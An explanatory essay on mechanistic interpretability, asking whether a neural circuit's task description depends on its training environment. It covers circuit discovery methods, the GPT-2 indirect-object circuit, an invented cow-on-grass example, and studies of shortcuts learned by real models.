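# Does a neural circuit's task depend on the environment it was trained in?

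## What does it mean to say that a circuit does a task?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Its results are often claims that a particular set of connected components does a task, such as detecting curves, adding numbers, or working out which person a sentence refers to. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit, and many of them hope that knowing a network's circuits will let them predict what it does on inputs that nobody has tried. Those predictions depend on which task the circuit is said to do. Saying that a circuit adds numbers, for example, implies something about how it handles sums that were never tested, but it is not obvious how much this implies or what evidence could support it.

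### Networks, activations and circuits

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

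A network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations change from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer passes on to later layers. If a language model represents the fact that a sentence mentions John twice, that representation must be somewhere in its activations for that sentence.

Most current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons process the information at a single position. Each component reads from a running total of earlier components' outputs and adds its own output to that total. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and arrows that researchers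 consider responsible for a particular behaviour.

The search for a circuit starts outside the network. Researchers pick a task that the network can perform and assemble a dataset of examples of it. Then they intervene on the components. In an ablation they switch a component off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over some reference set of inputs, and see how far the output degrades. In patching they run the network on one input while copying in a component's activation from a run on another input, and see whether the output follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the importance of a set of components S for an input x as

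M(f(x)) − M(f(x, with the activations of S replaced))

where f is the network and M is a score on its output, for instance how strongly it favours the right answer over a wrong one. Path patching makes the same replacement along a single arrow of the graph and so shows which connections matter as well as which components. Researchers average these effects over the dataset, discard whatever makes little difference, and keep the rest.

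What they keep has to pass a further check. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run what is left, and compare it with the whole network. Faithfulness is the measure of how closely the two agree. In the version that Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use, it is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the circuit's score, m(G) is the whole network's score, and m(∅) is the score of a baseline in which the circuit itself is ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. The value can also exceed 1. Researchers compute all these scores on the dataset they started with or on more examples constructed the same way.

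### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the best-known circuit in a language model. The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by present standards, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the study as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand.

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". John, the subject, gives the drink, and Mary, the indirect object, receives it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the receiver's name above the giver's 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the receiver's name roughly 35 times as probable as the giver's.

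Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three of these classes form the main mechanism. Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John", attend back to the first one, and record its position. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) read that information and make later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary", into the output. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together provide a second way of detecting the repetition, Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the correct answer, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over when researchers ablate the regular ones. The circuit as a whole finds all the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

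The causal evidence for this account is good. In one patching experiment, the researchers swapped the giver and the receiver in each sentence, then copied the activations of only the four S-Inhibition Heads from the swapped sentences into runs on the originals. The model's preference flipped from 3.55 in favour of the receiver to 3.16 in favour of the giver. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's average score gap. It did less well on a harsher test, a search for damaging combinations, which found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. The list of 26 heads is therefore incomplete. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, and Franco and Rohr (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, have since found that a model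 can use different circuits for sentences with different structures. But if the account is right as far as it goes, what does it tell us to say that this circuit "does indirect object identification"?

### Wiring, function and task

One way to describe the circuit is by its components and how they connect. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer number first, then head number) feed the part of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 that determines where those heads attend. Ablation and patching are good ways to test this description.

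We can also describe a circuit by the function it computes, which is its mapping from inputs to outputs, without mentioning what the inputs stand for. For example, if N is a list of a hundred tokens, and one token from N occurs once in the input while another occurs twice, the circuit raises the score of the token that occurs once. Someone who knew no English could check this by feeding in token numbers and reading off scores. The rule doesn't require grammar either. The string "John Mary Mary" has no indirect object, but the rule still applies and picks out "John". A very small model can implement such a rule. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can solve a simplified version of the task with only six possible names, whereas a model with a single head narrows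 the choice to the two names in the prompt but gives them equal probability.

Differently wired circuits can compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five language models, some using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits looked specialised when compared connection by connection, but they were interchangeable in use. A core that most of them shared recovered at least 99 per cent of performance in all but the smallest model. Conversely, knowing that a model achieves some input-output function does not tell anyone how it does so, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025).

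"The circuit identifies the indirect object" is a third kind of statement, a task description. It describes a relation between the input and the correct answer, called the task relation. Here, the correct answer is the name of the person who receives something in the sentence. To check whether the relation holds, one has to read the sentence as English and work out who did what to whom. Inspecting the 26 heads can't settle this, because the relation concerns the language the inputs come from.

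Philosophers draw a related distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that has the causal effects) and its content (the outside condition the state stands for). Williams and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. They also ask what makes an internal state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. Similarly, when the Name Mover Heads copy "Mary", what makes it stand for the receiver of the drink, as opposed to the name that happened to occur once?

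### How the dataset supplies the task

In practice, researchers define a circuit's task by choosing a dataset. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that a task in circuit studies is a human-defined concept with no formal specification, which researchers make workable by choosing input-output pairs to represent it. Barez and colleagues also write that this line of work defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. Taken literally, this definition limits the claim about GPT-2 small to one that is easy to defend, that the circuit reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a certain collection of sentences. The label "indirect object identification" implies a much broader claim, since indirect objects appear in many other kinds of sentences.

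Wang and colleagues built their dataset from 15 templates, 100 English first names, and about 20 common words for places and objects. In thirteen of the templates, one person gives or intends to give something to another, and in the other two, one person speaks to another. Each template has one version that names the giver first and one that names the receiver first, so a circuit that always picked the first name would fail half the time. But in every sentence the giver's name appears twice and the receiver's once. "The name that occurs once" and "the name of the receiver" therefore always pick out the same token, and a faithfulness score computed on this dataset cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

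To ablate (switch off) a head, the researchers replaced its activation with an average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. They averaged within each template so that they would remove only information about the names and keep information about grammar. This is a sensible way to isolate whatever handles the names, but it also means that the experiment held the sentence's grammar constant, even though they gave the circuit a grammatical label.

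Here, a system's environment is the source of its inputs, together with the statistical patterns that hold in that source. A regularity is a pattern that holds in one environment but may fail in another. In the fifteen templates, for example, the giver's name appears twice and the receiver's once, a regularity that often fails in ordinary English.

Wang and colleagues tested their own account by adding a sentence that repeats the receiver's name, "Mary had a good day," between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The share of cases in which GPT-2 small preferred the giver rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the rise. A human reader has no more trouble with the added sentence about Mary than with the original text. The result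 is what one would expect if the model relied heavily on repetition. But the model still favoured the receiver about three times in four, which the recipe alone cannot explain, because it leaves no name to output when both names are repeated.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up with similar sentences, on which the model preferred the receiver about 89 per cent of the time. The isolated circuit did better than the whole model, with a faithfulness of 1.29 when the receiver's name occurred twice and 2.59 when it occurred three times. The ablation caused this. In the original sentences, only the second "John" had mattered to the heads that detect repetition, so isolating the circuit meant cutting the paths into those heads from every other word. "Mary" also repeats in the new sentences,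 but with those paths cut, the heads couldn't detect it. The circuit answered correctly because the researchers had used their own knowledge of which name was the giver's to define it.

When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's behaviour came much closer to the model's. The enlarged circuit still used all 26 heads. Both it and the model did better when the receiver's name came first in the sentence, and the researchers traced this effect to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first. Part of the model's success on these sentences therefore depends on the order of the names, which, like repetition, is unrelated to receiving a drink.

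The new sentences exposed gaps in the descriptions of the indirect-object circuit's wiring and function, as well as its task. Suppose instead that the descriptions of its wiring and function are complete and correct, so that the rule "drop the repeated name" applies to any input. Given "Mary was thirsty when Mary arrived, so John gave a drink to", the circuit returns "John", although the indirect object is "Mary". It still computes the same function with the same parameters, and only the claim that it identifies indirect objects has failed. Was that claim true of the circuit as long as the sentences followed the templates, or was it never true?

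## How can a circuit stay the same while its task description becomes false?

Researchers rarely know the whole function that a real circuit computes, so a surprising result on new inputs may mean only that their description was incomplete. An invented example avoids this problem because whoever invents it specifies the whole function.

### A circuit that responds to grass

Cows on grass are a common example in machine learning. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of how well vision systems recognise animals in unfamiliar places, described systems that recognise cows on alpine pastures but miss or misclassify them on beaches. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the example into a thought experiment. A network learns from pictures that mostly show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, and ends up labelling green landscapes as cows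 and beige ones as camels.

This network and all its numbers are also invented. The network takes a picture and answers "cow" or "no cow". A single circuit determines the answer, and it outputs "cow" exactly when the picture shows grass. Three environments supply 1,000 pictures each. In every environment, half the pictures contain a cow and half show grass, but how often cows and grass appear together differs between environments.

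| Picture | A | B | C | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 250 | 25 | "cow" (right) |
| Cow elsewhere | 25 | 250 | 475 | "no cow" (wrong) |
| Grass, no cow | 25 | 250 | 475 | "cow" (wrong) |
| Neither | 475 | 250 | 25 | "no cow" (right) |

In A the network classifies 475 + 475 = 950 pictures correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. In B it classifies 500 correctly, or 50 per cent, which is the level of chance. In C, which reverses A's correlation, it classifies only 50 correctly, or 5 per cent.

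The network's parameters are the same in all three environments, so it gives any particular picture the same answer whichever environment the picture comes from. The description "this circuit outputs 'cow' when there is grass" is true in all three. "This circuit detects cows" is roughly accurate in A, but it is useless in B and misleading in C.

The task relation here is "there is a cow in the picture". A has a regularity that links this relation to grass: 95 per cent of the cow pictures show grass, and 95 per cent of the others don't. Grass is therefore a proxy, which is a feature that the circuit responds to and that is correlated with the task relation only because of a regularity. A learned rule that uses a proxy in place of the task relation is a shortcut. Whether a feature counts as a proxy depends on which environments we consider. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious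 "when we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past. If every picture the network ever received showed grass exactly when it showed a cow, this circuit would never give a wrong answer.

Training can produce such a circuit even when the cows are visible, because it reduces average error, and in A the grass rule removes all but 5 per cent of that error. The grass rule may also be easier to learn. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes an artificial dataset with the same four kinds of example, using camels on sand as the alternative to cows on grass. The numbers that describe the background are a hundred times as large as those that describe the animal. A model can reach perfect accuracy from the animal alone, but only with very large parameters, so early in training, small adjustments improve the model much more if they use the background.

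The 50 exceptions in A do count against the description "detects cows". *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes this point about a dataset in which 80 per cent of the cow pictures have grass, where the remaining cows already show that "cow" can't mean grass. Sorting the network's errors in A by background would show that it misses every cow that isn't on grass. The templates for the indirect-object circuit contain no such exceptions, since the giver's name always appears twice. But the same paper acknowledges that if every exception is treated as decisive, a few pictures labelled "cow" that contain no cow would start to rule out the features of cows as well.

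### What the answer tells us about cows

Accuracy measures how often the answer is right. We can also ask how much the answer tells us about whether there is a cow, which is what mutual information measures. It is the uncertainty about the cow before we see the answer minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, in bits. Half the pictures contain cows, so the uncertainty beforehand is exactly 1 bit. In A, either answer has a 0.95 chance of being right, and the remaining uncertainty is

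H = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The answer therefore carries about 0.71 bits of information about cows. In B, the chance of a cow is one half whatever the answer, so the answer carries no information. In C, the chance that the answer is right is 0.05. The formula has the same two terms in the opposite order, so the result is again about 0.71 bits.

A network with 5 per cent accuracy is as informative as one with 95 per cent, because someone who knew that the pictures came from C could reverse every answer and be right 95 per cent of the time. Mutual information measures how closely the answers are related to the presence of a cow, whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong, so it is the same in A and C.

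To use this information, someone has to know which environment the pictures came from, and nothing in the circuit indicates that. Pooling the pictures from A and C gives 500 of each kind, the same proportions as in B, so the answers carry no information about cows for someone who can't tell the two sources apart. How much information the circuit's output gives about cows therefore depends on both the circuit and its environment. Brette raises a similar objection in neuroscience in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* He argues that when researchers say neurons encode some property of a stimulus, the code depends on details of the experiment that the neurons' activity doesn't carry.

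### What the standard experiments would find

Suppose researchers ablate the circuit and the network then answers "no cow" to everything. Half the pictures have no cow, so its accuracy is now 50 per cent in every environment. Accuracy has fallen by 45 percentage points in A, stayed the same in B, and risen by 45 points in C. Researchers who worked only in A would conclude that the circuit is essential for detecting cows. In B they might conclude that it has no effect on detection, and in C that it makes detection worse.

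Yet in each environment, the ablation changes the network's answer on the 500 grass pictures from "cow" to "no cow". In A, this makes 475 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right. In B, it makes 250 right answers wrong and 250 wrong answers right, so the score doesn't change. In C, it makes 25 right answers wrong and 475 wrong answers right. The circuit has the same causal effect on the output in all three environments, but its measured importance varies because the score depends on which pictures contain cows.

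Patching can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the researchers copy the circuit's activations from a run on a random cow picture from A into a run on a random picture without a cow. The answer changes from "no cow" to "cow" if the cow picture has grass and the other picture doesn't. Each condition holds with probability 0.95, so the answer changes in about 90 per cent of pairs (0.95 × 0.95). This looks like strong evidence that the copied activations carry information about whether a cow is present.

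In B, the same experiment changes the answer from "no cow" to "cow" in only 25 per cent of pairs. In C, it does so in only 0.25 per cent, while about 90 per cent change from "cow" to "no cow". If the researchers match the backgrounds, so that both pictures show grass or neither does, the answer never changes in any environment. All the changes come from grass, which usually appears with cows in A.

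Measuring faithfulness also fails to show that the task description has become false. When the researchers isolate the circuit, it gives the same answer as the whole network on every picture in all three environments, because both base their answers on the grass. With accuracy as the score, the faithfulness formula gives (95 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 1 in A and (5 − 50)/(5 − 50) = 1 in C. In B it gives 0/0, so the researchers would have to compare the answers picture by picture, and they would find that all of them match.

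Nainani and colleagues found scores well above 1 for the indirect-object circuit, which revealed a gap in the account of its wiring. The account of the cow circuit has no such gap, and that circuit's perfect score in C is compatible with wrong answers for 95 per cent of the pictures.

### What changes between the environments

A change in the statistics of the inputs from one environment to another is a distribution shift. Moving from A to C introduces no new kind of picture and only changes how common each kind is. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines this sort of shift by dividing an input into a core part, x_c, and a spurious part, x_s. If y is the correct label, then

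P_train(x_c | y) = P_test(x_c | y), but P_train(x_s | y) ≠ P_test(x_s | y)

In the example, cows look the same in A, B and C, but the probability that a cow picture shows grass falls from 0.95 in A to 0.5 in B and 0.05 in C.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this a correlation shift and distinguish it from a diversity shift, in which features appear in one environment and not the other. They measure both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a feature z with separate values, such as grass or no grass, the correlation shift between environments with probabilities p and q is

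½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

where z ranges over the values found in both environments. Grass appears in half the pictures everywhere, so the square root is always 0.5. Between A and B, the chance of a cow given grass falls from 0.95 to 0.5, and the chance of no cow rises from 0.05 to 0.5. These differences add up to 0.9, and pictures without grass give the same total. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45. Between A and C it is 0.9. The network's accuracy drops by exactly these amounts, 45 and 90 points, because its answer depends only on grass and grass is equally common in all three environments. The diversity shift is zero in both cases.

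Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land, as in A. The test set splits each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, as in B. Arjovsky and colleagues built a counterpart of C by colouring handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in 80 per cent of one training set and 90 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of test images. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 87.4 per cent on the training images to 17.1 per cent on the test images. A rule that used colour alone would have fallen from 85 to 10 per cent, so the network seems to have relied mostly, but not entirely, on colour.

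Comparing environments can also help to tell a proxy from the task relation. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The cow's appearance passes this test, but grass fails it if the training data include both A and B, because the chance of a cow given grass is 0.95 in one and 0.5 in the other. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the method works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments. If every training set had A's proportions, the only evidence against using grass would be the exceptions within each set.

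### When the circuit is no longer the same, or no longer works

In the cow example, the task description becomes false only because the circuit's function is no longer linked to the task. The same circuit runs and still computes the function that researchers attributed to it. In a real network, a drop in accuracy or a failed explanation after a shift can have other causes.

One possibility is that a different circuit takes over. The network may still do the task, but the claim that this particular circuit does it becomes false. Rai and colleagues found signs of this in a task where a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In one model, a circuit found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four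 tasks and three models. The circuits carried over in both directions in only 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

Faithfulness can reveal a takeover on new data, though it can't reveal the failure in the cow example. It helps less when the original dataset mixes inputs that the network handles in different ways. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition problems and box questions, and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit they had found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The circuit from the mixture contained parts of both mechanisms, which was not apparent from its good scores.

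A difference in wiring isn't enough to show that another mechanism has taken over. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that choosing different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit, and the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked different but were interchangeable. That study also checked that its method could detect a real difference. It trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuits the method then found in those models differed in function as well as wiring. The useful test is therefore whether a circuit found on the old inputs still reproduces the network's behaviour on the new ones.

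Inputs can also fall outside the range that a circuit handles. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with up to ten levels of nesting. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The models were almost perfect on strings with new arrangements of brackets, but their accuracy was about 75 per cent on more deeply nested strings. Finding the last unmatched bracket is the right way to do the task at any depth, so this account involves no proxy. The models carry out the procedure less reliably beyond the depths they were trained on. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend only to its top-scoring bracket, accuracy on the deep strings rose slightly,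 which suggests that some errors came from attention spread over several brackets.

On even stranger inputs, a network's answers may stop depending on the input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for the cow network would be a 50 per cent chance of a cow. The researchers found that activations shrink as they pass through the later layers, so fixed terms come to dominate the output. Some inputs, such as those designed to fool the network, were exceptions. If heavy image noise had this effect on the cow circuit, the parameters would still determine an output for every picture, but the circuit would no longer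 output "cow" exactly when there was grass. The descriptions of its function and its task would then both be false.

Real shifts often combine these changes. Photographs from another country might show fewer cows on grass, and also unfamiliar breeds, plants and light. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a medical dataset whose training images come from three hospitals and whose test images come from a fourth. Differences in how the hospitals stain their tissue slides may break a correlation the network relied on, and may also introduce colours it has never processed. Lower accuracy at the fourth hospital would not show which of these had happened. To show that a circuit has stayed the same while its task description has become false, researchers need to find that the circuit still reproduces the network's answers on the new data, and that the stated function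 still predicts the circuit's outputs there.

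## Which shortcuts learned by real networks depend on their training data?

Researchers knew about shortcuts in real networks long before they could trace them through circuits. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In common training sets, the second sentence usually follows when the two share most of their words. A model that learns this rule will conclude from "the cat chased the dog" that the dog chased the cat. Networks that read chest X-rays can learn a similar shortcut, because the images often carry marks that differ between hospitals. If most of the sick patients in the training data come from one hospital, a network can predict disease from that hospital's marks, and it will do worse on images from other hospitals.

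Researchers usually test for a shortcut by breaking the regularity it depends on and checking whether the network fails on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If it does, the network probably relied on a proxy, but this behavioural evidence doesn't show which components were responsible or whether they still worked the same way after the change. To get mechanistic evidence, researchers have to locate the components that carry the proxy's effect and intervene on them, both where the regularity holds and where it fails.

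### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a regularity into a training set. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and grouped them by relation (country, genre, founder and so on). They gave each relation its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, by training them further on a smaller dataset of about 21,600 examples. They tested the models on pairs in their usual pattern and in a pattern that belonged to another relation.

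The models completed 92 to 94 per cent of the pairs correctly with the usual pattern. With a borrowed pattern, accuracy fell to 42 per cent for the smallest model, 51 for the middle one and 40 for the largest, so it didn't consistently improve with size. The largest model also scored 93 per cent when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the same as with synonyms. But the pattern alone wasn't enough, as that model's accuracy was only 13 per cent when the researchers filled the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech.

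This is not a clear case of a shortcut. The researchers made the wording vague so that it wouldn't reveal the subject area. One pattern reads "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which could link Paris to France, Europe or the Seine. Ordinary questions usually name the relation, but here the only clues to it were the first name in the pair and the sentence pattern, so a model that used the pattern wasn't ignoring a better clue.

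Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they hadn't fine-tuned. On a dataset of tweets, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judged sentiment correctly 85 per cent of the time when reworded instructions kept their usual pattern, and 48 per cent when the pattern came from another domain. On a language-inference dataset, the same change lowered its accuracy from 61 to 46 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick only from 84 to 81 per cent. The effect varies considerably between models and tasks, and all of this evidence comes from the models' outputs rather than their internal workings.

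### Accidents in post-training data

Models can learn regularities that nobody planted in their training data. Developers turn a language model into an assistant by post-training it on a combination of many datasets with different purposes. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended patterns in this data. They mainly studied Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 using publicly available post-training data.

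Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93 per cent of those with parts numbered 1 and 2. To test whether these examples were the cause, researchers trained a set of models, varying both the number of two-part problems with the phrase and the number with it removed. Models whose post-training data didn't include the phrase never used it. The others used it more often as examples with the phrase were added, and less often as examples without it were added.

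This is good evidence about where the habit came from, since the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the data. But each point on the grid is a different network with different parameters, so the experiment can't show one mechanism working in two environments. The phrase also doesn't affect whether the answers are right, so no task was lost.

Tülu 3's habit of contradicting people is closer to the cow example. One of its datasets is used to train it to reject false assumptions, and about 250 of the roughly 11,000 prompts are questions about when somebody invented something they didn't, such as James Watt and the airplane. In those examples, a question of the form "When did X invent Y?" always has a false premise. The trained model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The task relation is that the premise is false, and the proxy is the form of the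 question. When Murray and colleagues removed some of the false-premise questions from the training data or added true-premise ones, models rejected fewer true premises and still rejected over 90 per cent of the false ones.

Two other experiments kept the network fixed and changed only its inputs. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65 per cent of the answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it makes up the library's output. Adding LaTeX to problems without changing their content increased its use of the library by 50 per cent and lowered its accuracy.

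In the other experiment, the researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions to match the layout of a dataset that asks for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, changed little, so the layout hadn't simply made the questions harder. Neither scale nor reinforcement learning reliably removes these habits. The researchers tested some of them in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 and found them in all three. Later stages of training strengthened some habits and weakened others.

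In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used training data in which the pattern had no exceptions. From a collection of restaurant reviews, they kept the positive ones that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that didn't, a total of 4,038. They fine-tuned models on half of these to predict the score, then tested them on 4,279 reviews with the pattern reversed. (In an earlier version of this set-up, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reviews about ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all others 0, 1 or 2.) As in the indirect-object templates, nothing in the training set distinguishes the task from the proxy, so only the reversed reviews can show which one a model follows.

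The researchers mainly wanted to know whether consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts, makes bad habits better or worse. The methods that generate new training labels had no systematic effect on the ambiance shortcut, whose strength fell in about half of 173 runs. The researchers had excluded runs in which the first round of fine-tuning failed to produce the shortcut. The results therefore describe what happens to a shortcut once a model has it, and don't measure how often models acquire one from such data.

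### Finding the shortcut inside the network

Finding a component that responds to the proxy doesn't show that the proxy affects the network's answers. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a network that reads chest X-rays, in which one attention head placed 34.6 per cent of its attention on written marks in 62 per cent of clinical images. When the researchers painted over the marks, the head's attention to the corners of the image fell in 158 of 200 cases, so the head was responding to the marks. But ablating it affected predictions for images with marks no more than predictions for images without them. The marks could still affect the network's answers, because other heads may carry the same information.

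In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after inserting one actor's name into a few of the positive training reviews and another's into a few of the negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3 per cent of the training set. They then tested the model by putting each name into thousands of reviews of both kinds. The model classified 84 per cent of positive reviews correctly when the reviews kept their original names. This fell to 54 per cent with the name from the negative training reviews and rose to 97 per cent with the name from the positive ones. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training data, the model misclassified every test review containing the name that had been paired with the opposite label in training.

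To find the cause, the researchers used path patching on 200 positive reviews that contained the bad actor's name, taking replacement activations from the same reviews with a neutral name. Most of the effect passed through a few late attention heads, mainly head 11.2 and, to a lesser degree, 10.10 and 10.6. These heads read information that the first multilayer perceptron had attached to the name. The researchers called them label heads because they push the output directly towards one label. They attend to the name and push towards that label regardless of the rest of the review.

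The researchers then ran reviews with a neutral name and patched in only this circuit's activations from runs with the bad actor's name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, which is 57 per cent of the drop that the name itself caused. On negative reviews, where the name suggests the correct answer, accuracy rose by 11.4 points, or 69 per cent of the name's effect. The circuit pushed the answer towards "negative" by about the same amount in both kinds of review, which helped only when the review was negative.

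In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

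On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent of the time. Because the four groups are the same size, these two figures also give its accuracy on each pairing. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

(a + b) / 2 = 61.9 and (a + 100 − b) / 2 = 87.4

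which gives a = 99.3 and b = 24.5. On the kind of people it was trained on, the classifier was almost perfect, and anyone who tested it only on them would have said that it recognises professions. On the others it was usually wrong, though it did better than the zero per cent that a pure gender rule would score.

The researchers looked for the circuit using only the original training data. Individual neurons are hard to interpret, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can name. The researchers looked at the text that activated each of the 67 features in the resulting circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They made these judgements without any biographies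 that broke the training data's pairing of gender with profession.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) studies vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The researchers trained a similar dictionary of features to reproduce the outputs of the networks' multilayer perceptrons, and used its weights to estimate how strongly one feature drives another. To find shortcuts, they searched for features that connect strongly to a class but rarely appear with it in a wide range of images. This search, which requires no prior guess about the shortcut, found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, in agreement with earlier findings about the same image collection. But connection weights and co-occurrence counts don't show how the network's answer would change without the graffiti feature, and the researchers acknowledge that their graphs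 don't fully capture causal relations.

Chen and colleagues ran a causal test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. They traced one circuit for images with water backgrounds and another for images with land backgrounds, and assumed that features in both circuits were about birds and features in only one were about backgrounds. They then ablated the supposed background features in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which had a simple classifier on top.

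*Certified Circuits* describes a method for making circuits depend less on the images used to find them. It keeps only the neurons that stay in the circuit when researchers make small changes to the image set. In a circuit for African crocodiles, the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to birds. An apparent shortcut that disappears this way may have come from the researchers' choice of images.

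### What changes when researchers switch the shortcut off

If a component carries a proxy's effect, ablating it should lower accuracy where the proxy agrees with the correct label and raise accuracy where the two disagree. This happened in all three ablation experiments. The figures below are percentages of correct answers before and after ablation.

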